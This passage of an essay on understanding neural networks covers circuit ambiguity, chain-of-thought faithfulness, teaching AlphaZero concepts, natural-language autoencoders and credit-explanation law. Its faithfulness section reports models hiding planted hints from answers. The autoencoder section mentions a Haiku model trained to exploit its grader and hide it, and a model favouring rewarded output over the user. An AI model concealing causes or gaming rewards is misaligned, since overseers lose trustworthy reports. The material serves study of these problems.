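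They first tried every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to describe each circuit's neurons as logical steps, and found an average of 536 per circuit. For example, suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so its value is 0 if both inputs are 0, 1 if one of them is 1, and 2 if both are. Its activations fit "or" exactly if "on" means at least 1, and they fit "and" exactly if "on" means 2.

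Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two procedures for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry out each one's steps. They tested the neurons with interchange interventions, copying an activation from the run on one input into the run on another and checking whether the output changed as it would if the network followed the procedure. Replacing Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku was the same kind of test. Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

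The median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logical tasks reduced the number, up to about four tasks. This gives some hope for language models, which have to use the same neurons for many tasks. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing by simplicity also left more than one account in the XOR experiments.

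Real language models show a related instability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites research in which paraphrasing the prompts for a behaviour caused a standard method to produce markedly different circuits.

Networks may still follow definite procedures despite these results. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list first, and two count. They made 100 transformers for each procedure, all at least 96 percent accurate, so accuracy was of little use for telling them apart.

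One method compares two models without describing how either works. It makes variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then checks whether a variant's activations are closer to its original's than to the other model's. The score is near 1 if this comparison can't separate the two models and near 0 if it always separates them. Pairs of models that used the same procedure scored high. Pairs that sorted in different ways averaged 0.43, and a sorting model paired with a counting model averaged 0.01.

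The method also worked on a task where earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Activations can therefore show that two models work differently, but they may still fit several descriptions of either model, as they did for the XOR network.

### Short accounts and accurate ones

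"It sorts the numbers and checks them" is true of 400 of Sun and Toneva's models, but it omits how each one sorts. Whether that matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, express this trade-off as a sum:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover what the model does

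A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections. Since the whole model is available, researchers can measure an explanation's length and its error separately, so Gauderis and colleagues suggest setting a limit on the error and choosing the shortest explanation that stays within it. The limit applies to every part the explanation covers, so a reader should be able to reconstruct what each part does from its description to within that limit. "This part is a mathematical function" is short and true, but it fails because nobody could rebuild the part from it.

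Someone still has to choose how much error to tolerate and which cases to measure it on. The length of an explanation also depends on the reader. "It computes an MD5 hash" is a complete explanation for some programmers, but most other people would also need to be told what an MD5 hash is.

The choice of cases can matter more than the tolerance. Suppose the lender in the loan example has 1,000 applicants, all with a debt of 2. 600 have an income of 4, and 400 have an income of 3. Fifty of the higher-income applicants have lived at their address for ten years, and everyone else has lived at theirs for one to five. The lender summarises its network as "We approve applicants whose income exceeds their debt by at least 2."

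| Applicants | Number | Summary predicts | Network's score | Network's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 4, one to five years | 550 | Approve | 0 to 2 | Approve |
| Income 3, one to five years | 400 | Refuse | −2.5 to −0.5 | Refuse |
| Income 4, ten years | 50 | Approve | −2.5 | Refuse |

The summary is right for 950 of the 1,000 applicants and wrong for all 50 long-term residents. If most of those 50 are elderly and a regulator is checking for age discrimination, they are the cases that matter. The lender could keep the summary if it allowed errors for 5 percent of all applicants, but not if it applied the same limit to long-term residents alone. Adding "and who have lived at their address for no more than five years" would make the rule slightly longer but correct for all 1,000 applicants.

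Anyone can follow the six-piece account for "The princess lost", but Braun and colleagues did not try to understand the 150-piece account fully, even though it covers only one clause.

### A model's own stated reasons

Asking the model would take much less work. Many current models write out their reasoning in readable text before they answer. But Haiku's description of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong, so researchers have tried to measure how often such accounts leave out a real cause of the answer.

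In the standard experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, once without and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a truthful account should mention it. When Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it switched, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

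Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size. Some switches may have been due to chance, since hosted models don't always give the same answer to the same question.

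These rates depend heavily on how the cases are judged. A second method, which first searched for telltale phrases and then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
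| The answer appears in the question's data tags | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Part of the gap comes from different definitions of acknowledgement. A model can mention the professor's opinion in passing and then present its answer as the result of its own analysis. A phrase search counts any such mention, but Claude was instructed to count only reasoning that depended on the hint. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8 percent in this study, up from 39 percent, but the increase isn't clear evidence of progress. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed.

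People who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned it, but only 28.6 percent of the answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers.

A planted hint is also an easy case, because the experimenter knows which cause the reasoning should mention. Nobody has a complete list of causes for an ordinary loan or medical question. Even if the reasoning correctly mentions one cause, that doesn't show that the rest of it is accurate.

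Written reasoning is still evidence, particularly on hard problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but that models sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. To test which is happening, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning and checks whether they affect what follows. If an error changes nothing, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

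Stated reasons can't replace an internal account, but we can use each to check the other. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares how the content of a model's written reasoning and the content of its activations change as the model works towards an answer. The two changed in more similar ways when the reasoning was faithful, especially near the end.

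### Accounts with a stated error

A readable account of a large model may be worth having even if it is incomplete. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation can do its job if it lets people predict or control the model, even when other explanations would serve equally well. An engineer who wants to stop a model from writing "her" after "princess" may need only the six pieces, but an auditor who has to rule out every other influence on that word also needs to know that the six pieces fail the adversarial test.

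This reply works only if people measure the error and publish it with the account. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report where a method failed, which behaviour it left unexplained, and how it compared with simple alternatives such as random directions. They also ask whether the result holds with a different random seed or a paraphrased prompt. In their view, researchers often show selected examples and leave out the failures.

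A single error rate may not be enough. The lender could truthfully publish "95 percent accurate" beside its one-line summary without revealing that all the errors involved long-term residents. "Correct for all applicants with up to five years at their address, wrong for all 50 with ten" is nearly as short and far more useful to the regulator. But the lender can write this only if it thinks to check long-term residents separately, and the summary gives it no reason to.

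## Can a machine's own concepts be put into words or taught to people?

Most readable accounts of a network use words people already have, such as "Texas" or "Colorado". But a network may also use a concept that nobody has named. The second unit of the loan network, for example, combines debt, years and income. Anyone can learn that concept from its formula because it has only three inputs. For larger networks, researchers have tried teaching a concept through examples, coining a word for it, and training a language model to describe it.

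### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and human players don't.

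They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in one layer's activations, meaning a list of numbers, v, with one entry for each activation. The concept's strength in a chess position is then

strength = v₁ × (activation 1) + v₂ × (activation 2) + …

Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own search to find v. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and picks the one it rates highest. The researchers compared this line with one it rated lower, and looked for a v that gave a higher strength at every step of the better line. If a neuron has an activation of 3 throughout the better line and 1 throughout the worse one, a v with a 1 for that neuron and zeros elsewhere would work. The method favours a v with few nonzero entries. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers required a lower strength instead.

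Many of the resulting lists represented familiar ideas or fitted only the position they came from, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. It was trained on some of those positions and tested on others. Students improved much more when trained on these positions than on random ones from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

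The second filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network, and measured how accurately they could rebuild each concept's vector v from the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed another 27.1 percent and left fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates. "Novel" here means that human games represent the concept less well, as seen through AlphaZero's network. A player may still have known the idea but rarely used it.

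Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They first worked on puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally worked on new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster's puzzles covered three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

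| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The overall success rate rose from 25 to 47 percent. Of the 13 concepts, the grandmasters improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for those counts. The gain may still be larger than chance would explain, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error implies.

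The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero puzzles, although the researchers did compare the student program with one trained on random positions. The grandmasters may therefore have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to it. They also note that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and they call the study a proof of concept.

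One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were trying to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which would have lost the game if the pawn had not advanced.

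On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Schut and colleagues write that it isn't clear exactly what the concept's positions have in common. They mention exploiting weaknesses and improving the placement of pieces, but warn that this description may not capture the whole idea. The experiment suggests that people can partly learn a concept that neither they nor their teachers can define. It didn't test whether the grandmasters could teach the concept to anyone else.

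People may not learn much from access to a superhuman program without this kind of selection. Strong Go programs have been freely available since 2017, and Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that these programs had improved expert play. In the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, argues that the same data show a minimal effect. One player's reading doesn't settle the matter, but it is a reason not to assume that experts automatically learn from a stronger program.

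### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues, including Been Kim, used chess puzzles instead of words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing the missing words. They argue that familiar labels encourage people to see human concepts in machines. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity matched the positive or negative tone of a text reasonably well. Calling the concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, would remind readers that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

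Researchers teach a language model a new word by adding a token with its own list of numbers. They put the word in prompts and adjust those numbers, but none of the model's other weights, until the model responds as their examples require. Hewitt and colleagues used examples that paired a preferred response with a less preferred one. They trained one word to control the length of responses and another to make them more varied. A third, "good_M", stood for the model's own idea of a good response.

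The words for length and variety are ways to teach human concepts to the machine. Only "good_M" helps people understand a machine concept, and they have to infer its meaning from the responses it produces.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even though a long description in ordinary language might express any new concept. People would find it hard to talk about houses, they say, if they had to describe one every time. A short word can also combine with others, as "house" does in "courthouse".

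But a short word is useful only to people who know what it means, and an outsider would learn nothing from the new word's list of numbers. Suppose the lender named the second unit of its network "drag". Telling an applicant "your drag was too high" would be accurate but explain nothing until somebody added the formula or showed how drag differed between applicants. Hewitt and colleagues also distinguish being able to refer to a concept from understanding it. They add that a new word should refer to something just beyond what the learner already understands, so a word that helps a chess champion may be useless to a beginner.

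A model can also define a new word itself. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then prompted the model to define them. Its definition of the word for incorrect answers was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". This definition would be of little use to a person, because "Paris is the capital of Germany" is complete, coherent and meaningful but wrong.

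The researchers tested such definitions by putting them into a model's prompt and measuring whether they produced the behaviour the word stood for. Some definitions contained "machine-only synonyms", words that seem unrelated to a human reader but have a similar effect on the model. A definition can therefore work well as an instruction to a model and still mislead a person.

### Describing an activation in sentences

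In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that writes whole paragraphs about an activation, where the J-lens gives only single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation from the residual stream and describes it in text. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original:

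share explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the pair's error is 3, the share explained is 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to make sense to people. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first have Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Both copies train on these guesses, which brings the share explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and then train on reconstruction.

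A good reconstruction proves that the text carries a lot of information about the activation in a form the reconstructor can use, but not that the sentences are true. The clearest evidence comes from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which used the open model Qwen2.5-7B and replaced the plausible guesses with implausible ones. After training, the autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as the ordinary version, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible.

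The two copies train together, so they can share a code. If the verbalizer always writes "a recipe" about legal texts, the reconstructor can learn to rebuild a legal activation from the word "recipe". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that the information isn't hidden in the exact wording. But these tests would miss the recipe code, because the description would still mention a recipe after each change.

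We can trust the descriptions only if they pass checks that don't rely on reconstruction, and those from Anthropic's autoencoders pass several. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

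They also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into changes in the model's activations. When Opus was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", changing the description to be about a mouse made it end with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time. In another test, the model's instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, it gave odd numbers more often. The second result is more convincing because the edited text didn't contain the new answer.

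The descriptions still include many false details, and further training did not reduce them. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more often right than names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. These patterns come from claims about the input, which researchers can check against the text. Claims about what the model "believes" or "plans" are much harder to check. The verbalizer is a language model too, so it could infer something from an activation that the original model never worked out.

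Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods.

### Solutions that physicists can't follow

An engineer may not mind using a design that nobody understands if it works. But Wengenmayr points out in *Artificial Inspiration* that in physics, such a black box undermines the goal of understanding a physical system.

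Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who researches AI's role in physics, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises a magazine extract from a book by Grace Huckins. Krenn thinks this outcome is avoidable because tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into pieces small enough for people to learn.

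Judging whether this works requires a test of understanding. Krenn and Champion (2026) use one from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that people understand an insight if they can apply it in new situations without doing the full computation. The new puzzles in the chess study were such a test. A physicist would fail this kind of test if they could check every line of a solution but couldn't predict what would happen in a slightly different experiment.

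Krenn's group built a program called Theseus with this standard in mind. It represents problems in quantum optics as graphs, so that people can reuse its solutions elsewhere. Scientific American reports that the researchers needed days or weeks to understand the output of an earlier program, MELVIN, but could understand Theseus's output almost immediately.

This is good evidence that the choice of representation matters. But Theseus produces readable solutions from the start, and Krenn's worry also applies to solutions from systems that weren't designed to be readable. Those solutions are harder to explain by breaking them up, because understanding the pieces may not be enough. Braun and colleagues, for instance, identified the 150 pieces behind one predicted word but did not fully explain how they worked together.

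Chess also makes teaching unusually easy. AlphaZero can supply any number of puzzles, each with a preferred answer, but science has no obvious equivalent, as Newsroom America notes. Scientists would also probably be dissatisfied with an ability they couldn't explain to their colleagues, even if it gave correct answers.

### Experts, officials and citizens

There is tentative evidence that experts can learn a machine's concepts. The four chess champions had spent years learning the patterns that AlphaZero's concepts build on, and Krenn's group already knew quantum optics. Schut and colleagues chose champions because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn concepts beyond it. They write that other learners may need different teaching methods.

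None of these studies taught a machine concept to anyone in the position of an official with a few weeks to examine a lender's model. The official also lacks the feedback the champions had, because running the model shows which applicants it would refuse but not which of them it should have approved.

Officials might have more use for written descriptions, which don't require them to learn a concept by practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested theirs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. Investigators with access to the descriptions could find the cause of its behavior even without the training data. But these investigators were AI agents, and researchers could grade their reports because they already knew the right answer. In a real inspection, an official would have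 to decide which sentences to believe. Officials might be able to learn in a few weeks to trust repeated themes over details and to ask for an independent test of any important claim, but nobody has shown this.

No evidence here shows that a citizen with only a few minutes can be taught a machine's concepts. Learning a new word would take examples that the person has no time to study, and a generated paragraph may contain false details that the person can't check. Experiments on whether ordinary explanations help lay people judge a system don't test this kind of teaching, because those explanations use concepts people already have. A refused loan applicant is better served by a statement in familiar terms, such as that a debt of 1.8 instead of 2 would have been low enough, provided someone with access to the model has checked it.

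## What explanation does the law require for an automated decision?

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a new or extended contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had assessed her finances by computer and rated her as not creditworthy. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how the agency had arrived at that rating, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. Its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets out what a company must explain to someone in her position.

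CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The phone company had turned CK down, but in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving the score relies on it heavily.

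Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision, and CK sued again. The Vienna court asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet would have to hand over. The expert listed the data it had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

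The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that a company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, so a complete trace of a large neural network doesn't either. A company also can't avoid the duty by arguing that its calculations are too complex.

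The Court said the Vienna court could, for example, decide that it is enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. For the loan applicant with an income of 3, a debt of 2 and one year at the address, it could be "You would have been approved with a debt of 1.8." The explanation has to help people contest the decision, which the GDPR also entitles them to do and which is hard to do without knowing the reasons for it.

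### Trade secrets and false explanations

Dun & Bradstreet argued that telling CK more would reveal a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information when access would compromise such a secret, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow a blanket rule like this. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see, though protecting a secret can't justify withholding everything.

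The Vienna court also worried that companies could give false explanations. If CK's data had received equal weighting and produced a good rating, the refusal made no sense. The Court of Justice replied that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it obtained the actual rating, including why it differed from the one it had sent CK. But the judgment doesn't require Dun & Bradstreet to give her everything she needs to check the explanation herself. Anyone who can run the model can easily check a counterfactual by changing the debt and seeing whether the decision changes. CK can't run it, so in practice she depends on an authority or court that can.

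### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has separate rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are in this category, unless they are used to detect fraud.

Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it properly. The developer must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks. Where relevant, the instructions must also cover how well the system works for particular groups and what information it can provide to help explain its output. A bank that buys a credit model would receive this information, but a loan applicant would not.

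Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right that CK used, Article 86 covers cases where an employee makes the final decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so its main use in lending will probably be for decisions that a person makes with a model's help.

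For credit, both articles were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, the EU published an amending regulation, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the regulation postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment. These obligations now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems that are part of regulated products.

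The postponement clearly covers Article 13. Whether it covers Article 86 is less clear, because that article is in a later chapter of the Act, on enforcement and remedies. But the Article 86 right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are in the same chapter as the postponed obligations. A refused borrower therefore probably can't use Article 86 before December 2027. The GDPR right doesn't depend on this timetable.

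### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US federal law has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has long had one for credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is responsible for Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and applies whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Under the regulation's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it denies credit, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or didn't reach the required score isn't specific enough.

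The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on the regulation, requires a lender's stated reasons to accurately describe factors it actually considered and to include every principal reason for the refusal. If "age of automobile" was a principal reason, the lender has to disclose it, even if the applicant can't see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Another law requires a lender that relies on a credit agency's score to disclose the key factors behind that score, but doing so doesn't by itself meet the duty to give reasons.

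The CFPB applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders still had to give specific reasons when their models were too complex for them to identify any. In the second circular, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders couldn't tick reasons on the regulation's sample forms when none of those reasons matched the real one.

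The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, but the regulation and its comments still require specific and accurate reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on July 21, 2026, and none concerns the notice of reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a lender's neutral-looking rule could count as discrimination because of its effect on a protected group. A lender that refuses a loan therefore still can't avoid giving reasons by claiming that its model is too complex to explain, although the CFPB no longer has a circular that says so explicitly.

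Starting January 1, 2027, Colorado will require more than federal law does. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data it used to deny them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. If a credit bureau has returned the wrong person's file, seeing the data would help the applicant more than any explanation of the model would.

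### What banks must understand about their own models

Bank regulators are concerned instead with whether a bank understands its models well enough to avoid losses and bad decisions. The main US document on this was a 2011 guidance letter known as SR 11-7, until the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on April 17, 2026. The new guidance still describes having independent experts challenge a model, testing it before first use, and continuing to monitor it. It mentions "interpretability measures" as one practical way to assess a model whose theoretical basis is hard to evaluate.

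But the guidance isn't enforceable, and examiners won't criticise a bank just for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model management leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary machine-learning models, which would include the loan network, but excludes generative and agentic AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its version as *Model Risk Management* (2026). That version also rescinds a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models and says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

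The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published in November, is a framework for the agency's examiners, and its title is the US government's new term for AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework covers credit decisions but creates no new expectations for banks. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework doesn't address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already requires the lender to give reasons, but an audit could check whether those reasons are the real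 ones.

### Must the lender mention years at the address?

In the loan network's trace, the applicant scores −0.5, and the lender requires at least zero to approve. With the other inputs unchanged, the applicant would be approved if debt fell to about 1.83, income rose to 3.2, or time at the address fell from one year to none. The last change would bring the score to exactly zero. Whether US law requires the lender to mention time at the address depends on whether it was a principal reason for the refusal.

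The CFPB's comments describe two acceptable ways to select the principal reasons, and allow others that give similar results. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of applicants who barely passed. Suppose those applicants have, on average, an income of 4, a debt of 2 and four years at the address. The table compares them with the first applicant and with someone who has lived at the same address for ten years. Both hidden units are active in all three cases, so each factor contributes a fixed number of points for each unit of its value.

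| | Points for income | Points for debt | Points for years | Score after subtracting 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of those who just passed | 10 | −6 | −2 | 0.5 |
| First applicant (income 3, debt 2, one year) | 7.5 | −6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Long-term resident (income 4, debt 2, ten years) | 10 | −6 | −5 | −2.5 |

The first applicant does worse than the comparison group only on income, and does better on residence. By this method the lender would give income as the reason and wouldn't have to mention residence, even though the applicant would have passed if they had spent no time at their address. The long-term resident does worse only on residence, so the lender must disclose residence as a reason.

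But the lender doesn't have to tell the long-term resident that ten years was too long. According to the comments, a lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people who read "length of residence" would probably assume that they hadn't lived there long enough. The long-term resident might then stay put and apply again later, losing another half point every year.

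EU law would probably require more. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, both applicants must be able to understand which of their data the lender used, including years at the address. The long-term resident would also have trouble contesting the decision without knowing that a long stay lowers the score. A counterfactual such as "You would have been approved with five years at your address" would make this clear. It would give the resident something specific to challenge, but it wouldn't explain why the lender penalises long stays, so it wouldn't resolve the complaint that the rule makes no sense.

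### Calculating reasons with Shapley values

The table works because each factor has its own points. A neural network doesn't generally work this way, since the effect of one input can depend on the others. Many lenders and researchers therefore use SHAP. It is based on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score:

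credit for an input = average over all orders of (score after changing that input − score before)

A reference applicant with an income of 4, no debt and two years at the address scores 6.5. Changing income to 3, debt to 2 and years to 1 turns this applicant into the first applicant, and the three changes can be made in six orders. Changing debt first lowers the score by 5, from 6.5 to 1.5. Changing it after income but before years lowers the score by 5.5, from 4.5 to −1. Changing it after years but before income lowers the score by 4.5, and changing it last lowers it by 5. Averaged over all six orders, the change in score from debt is −5.

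The choice of reference matters a great deal.

| Reference applicant | Credit for income | Credit for debt | Credit for years | Total difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 4, debt 2, four years (score 0.5) | −2.5 | 0 | +1.5 | −1 |
| Income 4, no debt, two years (score 6.5) | −2.25 | −5 | +0.25 | −7 |

The main reason for the same refusal is income in the first row and debt in the second. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the applicant with different people. The CFPB's comments let US lenders compare an applicant either with people who barely passed or with all applicants.

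Some versions of SHAP could also produce an unlawful notice. As the earlier example of income and tax showed, one version can credit an input that the model never uses. The comments allow only factors that the scoring system scored, so the lender couldn't give "tax paid" as a reason.

### Calculating counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their method looks for an altered applicant, x′, who is as similar as possible to the real one, x, but gets the desired result. It minimises

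λ × (score of x′ − desired score)² + distance between x and x′

where a larger λ makes reaching the desired score more important than staying close to the real applicant. Someone has to decide how to measure the distance, which involves questions such as whether one year at an address is a bigger change than one unit of debt.

A lender can usually choose from many accurate counterfactuals. The first applicant would also have been approved with an income of 3.1 and a debt of 1.9. "You would have been approved if you had just moved in" is equally accurate, but a lender might prefer not to give that explanation.

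A counterfactual can also be bad advice for a future application, because it describes a past decision. Suppose the applicant takes a year to reduce the debt to 1.83 and then reapplies with the same income. The score is still −0.5, because the extra year at the address has cancelled out the improvement. The lender's explanation was true, but it held the years at the address constant, which the applicant can't do without moving.

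### Why these reasons don't describe the mechanism

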